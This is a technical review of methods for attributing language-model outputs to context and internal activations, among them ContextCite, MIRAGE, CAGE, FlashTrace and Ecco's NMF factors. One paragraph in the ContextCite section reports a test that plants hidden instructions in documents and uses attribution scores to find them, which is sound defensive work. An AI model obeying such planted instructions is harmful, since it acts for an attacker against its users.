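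KL divergence identified context-sensitive words at least as well as measures based only on the generated token's probability. The share of total saliency that fell on the context did poorly at this task. Gradient norms were the most robust method for scoring the context. The best single attention head lost the most agreement when the words selected in the first step replaced the human-marked ones, even though the researchers had picked that head for its match with the human marks. Every method's results varied widely between examples.

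Some of PECoRe's apparent mistakes came from gaps in the annotation. The subtitle annotations covered only pronoun gender, but PECoRe also selected words such as the formal *votre* ("your"), which the model had matched to the formal address in earlier sentences.

Qi and colleagues' MIRAGE method adapts PECoRe to retrieved documents. For each context-sensitive token in an answer, it keeps the highest-scoring context tokens, either the top three or the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them. Each sentence then gets the citations of all its context-sensitive tokens.

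The main test used 1,144 short answers from XOR-AttriQA, a dataset in which people had judged whether each document supports the answer. It compared MIRAGE with TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model that judges whether one text implies another. The table gives the percentage of judgements that matched the human ones, using the top-5% rule for MIRAGE.

| Method | Extra requirement | Average | Lowest of five languages |
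|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE | 11-billion-parameter model | 68.0 | 33.8 |
| TRUE on translated text | The same model and a translation service | 84.2 | 81.7 |
| MIRAGE | None | 83.4 | 80.1 |
| MIRAGE, calibrated | 142 annotated examples | 86.7 | 83.0 |

They also tested longer answers to questions from ELI5, a dataset from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, with five retrieved documents per question. No human judgements were available, so they used TRUE to determine which citations were correct. On Zephyr's answers, MIRAGE had an F1 score of 45.6, compared with 30.6 for Zephyr's own citations. On Llama 2's answers, MIRAGE scored 27.6 and Llama 2's own citations scored 26.0. MIRAGE found more of the supporting documents for Llama 2's answers (29.1% against 19.8%), but a smaller share of its citations were correct (26.2% against 37.9%).

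All these results measure whether the cited document supports the answer, as judged by people or by a model standing in for them, not whether the document affected the answer. In one ELI5 case, the model wrote that entering a code *prevents* false alarms, while Document 3 described using the code to stop a siren that had already gone off. TRUE and the model's own citation both pointed to Document 3, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE because the document doesn't support the claim. But the model may well have misstated what it read in Document 3, and if so, a method for tracing influence should have pointed there. Removing the document and running the model again would help show whether it influenced the claim.

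### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, base their scores on such removals:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Delete each sentence with a probability of one half, and record the probability p that the model gives to the original statement. Repeat this with 32 or more random deletions.
3. Fit a linear model to the results, as LIME does, with log(p / (1 − p)) as the number to predict.

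The fit counts all altered prompts equally and uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero. LASSO suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. For the same reason, 32 altered prompts can be enough for a context of 98 sentences, while removing sentences one at a time would take 98 runs.

One question asked which artist had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. Llama 3 70B answered "Steven Wilson". The two highest scores went to the sentence with the album's release date (7.96) and the sentence about Wilson's work with King Crimson (5.17). According to the fitted model, deleting the King Crimson sentence would divide the odds of the statement by about 176.

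Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested how well the scores predicted effects on the model. They deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured the fall in log-probability, then checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of new random deletions. They ran Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset. Using 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradient norms, text similarity and single-sentence removal. Attention came close on Llama but did badly on Phi. The tests give ContextCite an advantage because it learns from the same kind of deletion, but this is less of a problem for a user who wants to know what deleting a passage would do.

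They also planted hidden instructions in documents to test whether the scores could be used to find them. For one type of attack on Llama 3, the planted text got the highest score in 90 of 91 successful cases. On two much smaller sets of attacks on Phi-3-mini, it got the highest score 90% and 85% of the time.

Like ablation, the linear model can miss redundant clues. If ten sentences repeat a fact, a random deletion removes all ten about once in 1,024 tries. A run of 32 deletions has only about a 3% chance of including such a case, so all ten sentences would probably score close to zero. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", removing the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few deletions to check the linear model's fit before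 trusting the scores.

### Models that return only text

ContextCite needs the probability of a chosen text, which many commercial services don't provide. ESCI, a method from August 2026, needs only prompts and responses. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* describes its two training stages. First, a scoring network learns to distinguish the target model's real prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones. A second network then learns to pick a few prompt sentences so that they fit a given output sentence well and the rest of the prompt fits it badly.

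Training ESCI takes 20,000 queries to the target model, and explaining a new prompt takes none. A version of LIME that also uses only text takes 1,000 queries per prompt, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total when explaining more than 20 prompts.

In the main test, models wrote biographies from lists of facts. Each original output sentence was scored with two prompts, one containing only the selected sentences and one with those sentences removed. The table shows the first score minus the second, so higher is better. It uses two measures, which are whether the new text implies the original sentence and the original sentence's log-likelihood.

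| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, implied | Gemma 2 9B, implied | Llama, likelihood | Gemma, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.204 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.147 | 0.014 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.180 | −0.130 |

These results measure effects on the model, and ESCI clearly beat random selection. But LIME did better in every column, and simply matching words between prompt and output did far better on likelihood. Methods that select more sentences may also have an advantage in this test. ESCI's agreement scores are even weaker evidence, because its judges on open-ended questions were other language models, not people. The main reason to use ESCI is that it needs little computation when run over many prompts. Those prompts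 have to be similar, because each trained version covers one model and one type of task.

| | PECoRe and MIRAGE | ContextCite | ESCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Model weights | Probability of a chosen text | Text output |
| What gets a score | Context tokens, which MIRAGE merges into documents | Sentences, or words with more deletions | Prompt sentences |
| Cost per answer | For MIRAGE, two forward passes and one backward pass per context-sensitive token | 32 forward passes, reusable for every statement in the answer | No queries after training |
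| Main evidence | Agreement with human or automated judgements of support | Effects of deleting sentences | Effects of deleting sentences, and agreement with other models |

### Influence and support

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which looks for the passages that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which looks for passages that support it. The methods above aim for contributive attribution. If a statement misrepresents the passage that caused it, a correct contributive citation still points to that passage.

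When Sarti and colleagues ran PECoRe on translations without human annotations, they found that a model had translated the rugby score "26-00" as "26:00". PECoRe traced this to the time "10:00" in the previous sentence. That sentence influenced the translation but did not justify it. A citation interface that displayed such links as "sources" would give readers false confidence.

Checking whether the context supports an answer takes a separate step. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the sentences that ContextCite had ranked highest for its answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model was better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones this way than when it reread the whole context. A person can do the same check by reading a few top-ranked sentences instead of every document.

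### Facts the model already knew

A passage can also support an answer without influencing it. If the model learned a fact in training, removing the passage that states it may change almost nothing, so the passage gets a low score. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) describes an example in which a small model was given Wikipedia passages and asked a question about Hawaii. PECoRe linked the model's side remarks, but not its answer, to the passages. The model still answered correctly when asked again without them.

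In the translation study, the largest OpusMT model translated the ambiguous word correctly in 83% of the subtitle passages. It needed the context to do so in 58% of passages. In the remaining 25%, it was right without the context, often because a default such as the masculine pronoun happened to be correct. If the model would have written the same token without the context, MIRAGE's published formula also gives every context token a score of zero, because the token and its foil are identical and their probabilities cancel out.

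A low score doesn't prove that the model relied on memory. Another passage may contain the same fact, or the model may have taken the information from an earlier part of its answer. If the answer is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the model can work out the age from the first sentence, so ContextCite may find no source for the age even though the context gave the year of birth.

Asking the question without documents shows whether the model could have answered from memory, but not whether it did so when the documents were there. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) instead compares a supporting document with an irrelevant one of similar length and structure, which avoids leaving a gap in the prompt. Users can also change the fact in the passage, such as by replacing 1990 with 1985. If the answer changes to match, the model is using the edited passage. If it stays the same, the model is getting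 the fact from its training or from another passage that still says 1990.

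## Following influence through earlier generated tokens

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a prompt says a pen costs 3 euros and asks what 4 pens cost, and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12, so the answer is 12". The model can copy the final "12" from its own reasoning. A method that explains only that final "12" may give low scores to the "3" and "4" in the prompt, even though different numbers would have led to a different answer.

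Attribution methods hold the earlier output fixed, so removing "3" from the prompt leaves "12" in the reasoning, where the model can still use it. The score therefore measures the prompt's direct effect on the answer but not its effect through the reasoning.

In the example below, a model reads prompt tokens p1 and p2, writes the reasoning token g1, and then writes the answer g2.

| Token explained | p1 | p2 | g1 |
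|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| g2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The direct scores for the answer are 0 for p1 and 0.2 for p2. Dropping the g1 column and rescaling the rest would make p2 look like the only prompt token that mattered. Including the paths through g1 reverses the ranking, giving p1 a score of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and p2 a score of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in an 8-billion-parameter model that had to trace values through a long text. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the total attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. The share of relevant input tokens that ranked in the top 10% of the input fell from 26% to below 10%. This pilot used a single example, so the figures only illustrate the problem.

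### CAGE

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, introduced CAGE, short for Context Attribution via Graph Explanations. It takes scores from an existing attribution method and follows the paths between them:

1. Score each generated token against all the text before it, including earlier output.
2. Replace negative scores with zero.
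3. Divide each token's scores by their total, so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting table A.
4. Sum over all paths: Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.
5. Add up the rows of Y for the tokens to be explained, and keep only the columns for the prompt.

A holds the direct links, A² the paths with one token in between, A³ the paths with two, and so on. The sum is finite because every link in the CAGE graph runs from an earlier token to a later one. All paths lead back to the prompt, so the prompt's scores for one generated token also add up to 1. The paper prints another formula that, read literally, leaves out paths with more than one token in between, so anyone implementing CAGE should use the matrix version.

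Walker and Ewetz applied CAGE to sentences instead of tokens to save computation. They compared it with the usual approach of adding up the direct prompt scores, using Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and three datasets. MorehopQA has multi-step questions, such as how many letters lie between the first and last letters of a film director's first name. In Facts, the model has to list three of nine claims from Wikipedia. Math consists of arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences added.

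The main test deleted the highest-scoring prompt sentences first and measured the area under the curve of the output's probability. The table gives this area, where lower is better, for the 8-billion-parameter models, with the result for direct scores first and CAGE second.

| Base method | MorehopQA, Llama | MorehopQA, Qwen | Facts, Llama | Facts, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.474 → 0.412 | 0.395 → 0.361 | 0.299 → 0.290 | 0.210 → 0.202 |
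| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.470 → 0.418 | 0.383 → 0.369 | 0.303 → 0.293 | 0.235 → 0.232 |
| Context length probing | 0.332 → 0.320 | 0.249 → 0.236 | 0.217 → 0.214 | 0.185 → 0.184 |
| ReAGent | 0.358 → 0.319 | 0.307 → 0.233 | 0.234 → 0.220 | 0.209 → 0.160 |
| Sentence removal | 0.341 → 0.307 | 0.305 → 0.230 | 0.245 → 0.227 | 0.207 → 0.159 |

CAGE won all 20 comparisons, and won all 20 again on a second measure that adds a penalty when the size of the scores doesn't match the fall in probability. Across the 40 comparisons, the average improvement was 11% and the largest was 30%. Both sides of each comparison used the same base method, so the gains come from following paths. The area fell by 23% to 25% with ReAGent or sentence removal on Qwen, but by less than 2% with context length probing on Facts. The 40 wins are not independent, because the second measure includes the first and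 both use the same examples.

The average gains of up to 40% reported in the paper's abstract come from a different test on the Math problems, which counts how many of the relevant sentences receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons on this test. The test measures plausibility and favors evenly spread scores, which methods that follow many paths tend to produce. In deletion tests on Math, CAGE won all 40 comparisons, with an average gain of 16%.

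### What multiplying scores assumes

CAGE replaces negative scores with zero, which removes inhibition (evidence against a token). If a word in the prompt made a reasoning step less likely, and that step made the answer less likely, the word indirectly favoured the answer. CAGE deletes both links, so the word gets no credit for this.

Dividing by the total hides how strong the influence is, as normalization does in Inseq. Even if the model would have written g1 after almost any prompt, p1 can still get 0.72 of the credit for the answer.

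Walker and Ewetz justify both steps by arguing that negative or unscaled scores can cancel out or grow uncontrollably over many links. Their tests on 100 inputs support using both steps for sentence removal. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the deletion area was 0.186 with both steps, 0.212 without the division and 0.214 without either, compared with about 0.24 for direct scores. For attention × integrated gradients, however, the version without the division did slightly better than the full method (0.346 to 0.351). This contradicts the paper's claim that relaxing the conditions consistently worsens the results.

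The multiplication is harder to justify. It treats scores as shares of causal influence that pass from link to link, but each link may depend on a different property of the token between them. Suppose a model adds 7 and 5, writes "12" and then writes "apples". The "7" in the prompt influenced which number the model wrote, and the presence of a number may have influenced "apples". CAGE would give "7" credit for "apples", but changing "7" to "8" would turn "12" into "13" and leave "apples" as it was. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as a structured abstraction, not a direct account of the model's computation.

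A more direct test is to change the prompt and let the model write new reasoning and a new answer. This captures the indirect effect without multiplying anything, but it may take many runs because sampled answers vary. Checking that the reasoning mattered also helps. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), a study of reasoning that has no effect on the answer, limited its attribution analysis to traces where the full reasoning gave better results than no reasoning.

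### The cost of long outputs

Following paths requires scores for every intermediate token, not only for the answer. A 100-token prompt and a 5,000-token output produce about 13 million scores. According to Pan and colleagues, integrated gradients can take over 10 hours for an output of that length. Scoring whole sentences reduces the number of links, but Pan and colleagues still consider CAGE to require too much computation for long contexts.

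Their own method, FlashTrace, explains many output tokens at once. If aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that output token i places on source token j, and vⱼ is the source's transformed value vector, then

Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ = vⱼ Σ aᵢⱼ, with both sums running over the output tokens i.

FlashTrace adds up the weights first, so it processes each long vector once instead of once per output token. It scores a source by how much the combined output vector would shrink without that source's contribution. To follow the reasoning, it first explains the answer, then uses the reasoning tokens' scores as weights in a second pass that explains the reasoning. For 5,000 output tokens, it took under 20 seconds on a machine with five large graphics cards, while the fastest alternative took over 38 minutes.

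Some of the evidence for FlashTrace's accuracy is strong. When the model had to trace a value through a chain of variables, FlashTrace placed 51% to 76% of the relevant input tokens in its top 10%, and no other method managed more than about 25%. But the second pass made almost no difference in the one deletion test that isolated it, on MorehopQA:

| Passes through the reasoning | Deletion area | With penalty for mismatched sizes |
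|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| One | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| Two | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| Three | 0.133 | 0.209 |

The reported scores don't support Pan and colleagues' claim that the improvement from the first pass is significant. The test measured the probability of the reasoning and the answer together, which should have favoured a method that follows the reasoning. The best competing method scored 0.146, so FlashTrace's lead on this dataset came from other parts of its design.

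Following paths mattered much more in *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that reason about images. Its method, VTRACE, sums over all paths as CAGE does, but multiplies each link by a constant so that a path's weight depends on its length. In a deletion test on image and text tokens together, leaving out the indirect paths worsened the area under the curve from 0.187 to 0.273. In one example, an officer's cap supported the answer through words such as "badge" in the reasoning. The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct score, 51st when the method followed only the strongest path, and 2nd when it summed over all paths.

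VTRACE computes its table of direct links once and reuses it, so explaining every generated token instead of one span raised the typical time only from 0.24 to 0.26 seconds. At around 3,000 tokens, VTRACE needed 31 GB of memory, compared with 87 GB for AttnLRP.

### Conversations with tools

An answer can also depend on a chain of earlier messages. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline's AI agent that told a customer their travel insurance would provide a full refund. Direct attribution gave the highest score to a message that confirmed the cancellation but contained nothing about insurance. Tokengeist attributes the claim to earlier messages, then attributes those messages in turn, until it reaches text from the user or the system's instructions. If it reaches a tool's result, it moves to the request that produced that result. Here it found the customer's original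 statement that they were cancelling for health reasons.

Across four models, direct attribution found 11% to 38% of the original sources, while Tokengeist found 82% to 94%. Part of this gain is built into the task, because one step of attribution cannot recover a chain of several steps. Tokengeist also raised the F1 score for links between messages by 23 to 44 points with the two strongest attention-based methods, so the gain did not come simply from returning more messages.

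These tests measure agreement with reference chains that other language models wrote and people partly checked. In one of the two datasets, GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's messages, and the attribution scores came from a different, open model. Those scores can show where the information for a claim appears, but not what influenced GPT-4.1.

### Selecting reasoning segments for training

Attribution can also rank the parts of the reasoning itself. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues combined attention and gradients into maps of how reasoning steps depend on one another. They found a recurring failure in which a model's early layers focused on the current step and barely used earlier text.

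Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, used such scores to choose training material. They split solutions to mathematics problems at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", then scored every token for its effect on the correct answer with integrated gradients. For a segment of N tokens, they computed two numbers:

- Strength = Σ |score| / √N
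- Consistency = |Σ score| / Σ |score|

A segment with the scores 3, −1, 2 and 0 and one with the scores 2, 2, 1 and 1 both have a strength of 3, but the first has a consistency of 0.67 and the second has a consistency of 1. Wang and colleagues kept the strongest segments, up to 70% of the total strength, and dropped those with a consistency above 0.8. They argue that scores with mixed signs indicate reflection, while uniform scores often come from restating a known answer.

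They then trained models on the full solutions but computed the training loss only on the selected segments. The table shows average accuracy in percent on six benchmarks, with greedy decoding and with sampling.

| Model | Greedy, all segments | Greedy, selected | Sampling, all segments | Sampling, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 44.8 | 46.9 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 62.1 | 64.5 | 65.5 | 65.8 |
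| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 44.2 | 45.6 | 43.4 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 30.4 | 33.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 |

Selection improved every result, but most of the gains under sampling were less than one point. On the smallest model with greedy decoding, choosing segments at random gave 45.1% accuracy, so the attribution scores helped beyond the effect of training on less text. Selecting by strength alone also reached 46.9%, and the consistency rule mainly made the answers shorter. Deleting the unselected segments from the training text lowered accuracy to 43.9%.

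The greedy results are sensitive to where a solution is split. With a different list of transition words, the same model reached a greedy accuracy of 51.5%, a larger change than the selection had produced. Its accuracy under sampling barely changed, from 51.7% to 51.5%.

The training gains show that the scores are useful for choosing segments, but they don't show that the scores measure influence correctly. Wang and colleagues say that integrated gradients capture indirect influence, but their procedure keeps the written solution fixed, so it can't show that an early segment led the model to write a later one. Scoring the solutions took about 7 GPU-hours, compared with 8 for fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model.

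### Support in the three libraries

Tracing influence through earlier generated tokens requires attribution scores for those tokens. Ecco and Inseq return these scores, but Captum does not. None of the three libraries has a built-in function for tracing influence this way.

Inseq users can do the calculation themselves, with `attribute_target` turned on for encoder-decoder models. In an example from Sarti and colleagues, a model was given the question "Does 3 + 3 equal 6?", and its prediction that the text should end depended on its own earlier "yes", which shows why scores for earlier output matter. Inseq's default gradient scores already meet CAGE's conditions, so the sum over paths takes one line of matrix algebra. However, the L2 norm removes the signs of these scores, so evidence against a token counts as a positive share instead of being set to zero.

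In Captum, a user can get the missing scores by adding the earlier output to the prompt and explaining one new token at a time. In either library, the sum over paths requires scores for every reasoning token as well as the answer's tokens.

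## Ecco's factorization of neuron activations

Attribution scores link output tokens to earlier tokens but leave out most of the model's computation in between. Ecco can also record neuron activations as a model processes and generates text, then group neurons that tend to be active on the same tokens.

### What Ecco records

A neuron in a feed-forward layer compares the vector h at the current position with its own learned vector k and produces one number, its activation:

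a = σ(k · h)

The function σ leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes most negative values close to zero. The layer multiplies each neuron's activation by a second learned vector and adds up the results, so a neuron with an activation of zero contributes nothing at that position.

DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of GPT-2, has 6 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 18,432 in total. In *Interfaces for Explaining Transformer Language Models* (2020), Alammar gave it the prompt "1, 2, 3" and let it continue counting for 30 tokens. The prompt has 5 tokens and the program never feeds the last generated token back in, so there are 34 positions and 626,688 activations.

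Most of these activations are close to zero, and many neurons behave alike. Alammar first sorted the neurons into clusters, which were still noisy, and then tried principal component analysis, whose negative values were hard to interpret. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) avoids negative values. It describes the activations as a sum of a few patterns, called factors, that cannot cancel each other out.

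### The factorization step by step

The user has to request activations when loading the model. According to the source code in Ecco's *NMF* documentation, the library then does the following:

1. Put the neurons of all layers on one axis of a table and the token positions on the other.
2. Replace every negative activation with zero.
3. Set the number of factors to 10, unless the user asks for another number or the text has fewer positions than that.
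4. Run the NMF function of scikit-learn, a general machine learning library, for up to 500 rounds from a random start with a fixed seed.

Users can restrict the analysis to a range of layers, but they should set both ends of the range. If they set only the start, the code mistakenly uses the number of texts in the batch as the end instead of the number of layers. With one text and a start at layer 3, this causes an error.

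If X is the table of activations, with one row per position and one column per neuron, NMF looks for two smaller tables, W and H, that minimize

Σ (X − WH)², with the sum running over all entries and no negative numbers allowed in W or H.

Each row of W gives the strength of every factor at one position, and each row of H gives the weight of every neuron in one factor. For the counting text and 10 factors, W has 340 entries and H has 184,320.

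Suppose a model with three neurons reads four words:

| Neuron | he | ran | she | sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Two factors reproduce this table exactly:

| Factor | he | ran | she | sat | Weights of neurons 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 2, 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 3 |

Neuron 2 has a weight of 2 in factor A, and A has a strength of 2 on "he". Multiplying the two gives the neuron's activation of 4. Most people would call A the pronoun factor and B the verb factor, but the algorithm uses no information about grammar, and "words that can be the subject of a sentence" would describe A just as well.

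A factor with a higher line in Ecco's display is not necessarily more important than one with a lower line, because doubling a factor's strengths and halving its weights would leave the product unchanged.

The display shows only the strengths. To see which neurons make up a factor, users have to get the weights from the `components_` attribute of the fitted scikit-learn model. Ecco uses the similar name `components` for the strengths, so the two are easy to confuse.

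### Factors in counting, code and prose

With two factors, one covered the numbers in the counting text and the other covered the commas. The number factor included 5,449 neurons and the comma factor included 8,542. The two shared 4,365 neurons, about 80% of those in the number factor, so the factors are overlapping patterns and not separate groups of neurons.

When Alammar asked for five factors, the number factor split into three, one each for the start, middle and end of the sequence. A fourth factor was active on the commas, and the fifth only on the first token. This first-token factor appeared in various GPT-2 examples. This may be because NMF minimizes squared errors, so a position with unusually large activations can take up a whole factor.

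A passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* gave more varied results. Ten factors for the first layer included one for pronouns such as "he" and "him", one for auxiliary verbs, one for linking verbs and one for commas. Others were active at the beginning, middle or end of the passage. In an XML file, separate factors followed the line breaks, the indentation and the symbols that open and close tags.

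Alammar took the beginning, middle and end factors as a sign that some neurons are sensitive to position. The claim in the 2020 article was more cautious, because the neurons might respond to something that attention had already computed from position. The factors might also reflect the passage's content, which changes from beginning to end. Moving the same sentences elsewhere in the text would help separate position from content.

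### Response and cause

The activations at each position relate to two tokens, the one the model has just read and the one that comes next. When the model reads "3" and then writes a comma, the activations are a response to "3" and also part of the computation that produces the comma. Ecco colours each prompt token by the activations from reading it, and each generated token by the activations from just before the model wrote it. A comment in Ecco's code calls the first a "response" and the second a "cause". The last prompt token and the first generated token are coloured by the same activations, so they always get the same value.

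"Cause" is too strong a word here, because NMF shows only that the neurons were active when the model wrote the token. In the counting text, numbers and commas alternate, so a factor that responds to a preceding number is active at exactly the positions where the model writes a comma. In the generated part of the display, this factor would appear to produce commas, and the counting text can't show which it does. A text in which numbers are sometimes followed by other words would be more informative.

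### Token rankings across layers

Ecco can also show how the prediction develops from layer to layer. The model normally applies its output head, which converts a vector into logits, only after the last layer. According to the *Output* documentation, Ecco applies it after every layer and ranks the vocabulary each time, a technique widely known as the logit lens. Users can list each layer's top candidates, follow the rank of the token the model finally chose, or compare particular tokens.

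Alammar gave DistilGPT-2 the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" and compared how each layer ranked "is" and "are" as the next word. The correct verb, "are", ranked below "is" in five layers and moved ahead only in the last. In the counting text, the commas reached the top of the ranking in earlier layers than the numbers did.

A low rank in an early layer doesn't prove that the model lacks the information there, because training fits the output head only to the final layer's vectors. GPT-2 also normalizes its final vector before applying the head, but Ecco's code skips this step for the intermediate vectors. So the late switch from "is" to "are" could partly reflect when the vectors become compatible with the head.

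### The BERT probing study

Alammar also tested whether feed-forward neurons carry information about parts of speech. The study recorded BERT's activations for 10,000 English tokens and trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict whether each token was a noun, a verb or something else. A second set of probes used the hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next.

A probe can score well by memorizing which words are nouns. To measure this, Alammar trained control probes on randomly assigned parts of speech. Selectivity is the real probe's accuracy minus the control probe's, so a high value suggests less memorization.

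Across BERT's 12 layers, accuracy was between 84.7% and 94.6% for the neurons and between 89.0% and 94.9% for the hidden states. The two diverged most in layers 2 and 3, counting from 0:

| Layer | Neurons, accuracy | Neurons, selectivity | Hidden states, accuracy | Hidden states, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.3 | 14.8 | 93.6 | 17.9 |
| 2 | 87.3 | 35.9 | 94.2 | 20.9 |
| 3 | 84.7 | 34.6 | 94.7 | 23.9 |
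| 4 | 94.2 | 18.9 | 94.9 | 27.5 |

Alammar found it curious that the hidden states improved while the neurons seemed to contain less grammatical information, and suggested that different layers may specialize in different parts of that information. However, subtracting the selectivity scores from the accuracies shows that the control probes' accuracy on neurons fell from 78.5% in layer 1 to about 50% in layers 2 and 3. The neurons in layers 2 and 3 may therefore have carried less information about the identity of the input word, with little loss of grammatical information. The probes also can't show whether BERT uses the information they detect.

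### Weaknesses of the factors

Ecco fits new factors to every text, so factor 5 in one passage has no connection to factor 5 in another. A factor that responds to pronouns in one passage of Dostoevsky may not respond to them elsewhere. The fitted NMF model contains the neuron weights needed to check this on new text, but the documented NMF class has no function for doing so.

The number of factors also affects the result. When there were two factors, one corresponded to counting, and when there were five, three did. With 18, some factors for the Dostoevsky passage corresponded to adverbs and word fragments, and higher numbers gave factors for single words such as "nothing" and "man". None of these numbers is the correct one. *Rank Suggestion in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) warns that even when the number of factors matches the number of known classes in the data, the factors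 may be unrelated to those classes.

Even with a fixed number of factors, several solutions can fit equally well. Suppose one neuron has activations of 2 on "he" and 1 on "ran", and another has 1 and 2. One exact solution has one factor active only on "he" and another active only on "ran". In a second exact solution, the factors are (2, 1) and (1, 2), so both are active on both words. Only the first seems to show a pronoun factor and a verb factor. *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) describes exactly when such alternatives exist.

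*Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) notes that practitioners often add constraints, such as sparsity, to narrow down the solutions, but Ecco adds none. According to *Algorithms, Initializations, and Convergence for the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014), the algorithm guarantees at best a local minimum, a solution that small changes can't improve, so users often try several starting points and keep the best result. Ecco uses one starting point with the same seed every time. Repeated runs therefore give the same factors, which may look more stable than they are. A user can test their stability by running scikit-learn with several other seeds on the activations that Ecco stores.

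Setting negative activations to zero does little harm in GPT-2, whose activation function never goes below about −0.17. In many newer models, however, each activation is the product of two quantities and can be a large negative number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes standard NMF as unsuitable for neural activations because removing the negative values may distort their structure.

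A person names each factor by looking at the tokens where it is strongest. Ecco does not test the name by changing the model. To test a factor named "pronouns", one could suppress its neurons and check whether the model gets worse at predicting pronouns but not other words.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are now a more common way to split activations into patterns. An SAE is a small network trained to rebuild a vector x from a list of feature activations f:

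f = g(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂), and x ≈ W₂f + b₁

Here g is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Training sets the weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. It also keeps most entries of f at zero, either with a penalty or by allowing only a fixed number of active features. For example, *Aligned Training* (2026) studied SAEs with about 65,000 features, 20 of them active at a time, for one layer of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

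Researchers train an SAE once on a large amount of text and can then apply it to any prompt, so its features stay the same from one text to the next. This solves one of the main problems with Ecco's factors but requires a large training run. The vector the SAE rebuilds also differs somewhat from the original, which leaves part of the model's computation unexplained.

The starting point matters for SAEs too. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) notes that two SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features. It also found that one variant seemed much more stable only because both runs were given the same initialization. Ecco's fixed seed can likewise mislead users into thinking its factors are more stable than they are.

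*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found more mixed results. A large set of features reappeared across seeds, but a smaller set did not. Most of the stable features disappeared when the SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Features could receive plausible descriptions without being reproducible, so a convincing name is weak evidence for an SAE feature or an Ecco factor.

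### Semi-non-negative factorization

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) also factorizes feed-forward activations, with two changes. Its method, semi-non-negative matrix factorization, requires only the strengths to be non-negative. The neuron weights can have either sign, so the method can keep negative activations. It also sets all but the largest weights in each feature to zero, which ties each feature to a limited group of neurons.

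They first tested whether features generalized beyond the text used to find them. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the inputs that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, more than 75% of the features matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. The results were similar to or better than those for public SAEs, and better than those for SAEs trained on the same data with the same number of features.

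In a second, causal test, Shafran and colleagues gave a model the prompt "I think that" and amplified one feature while the model wrote a continuation. They tried seven strengths in both directions, with eight continuations each, and GPT-4o-mini rated how well each continuation expressed the feature's concept and how fluent it was. Across all tested layers, the features steered the text better than SAE features did.

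They also often matched or beat difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about a chosen concept. The abstract states that the new features outperform this method, but the results by layer are more mixed.

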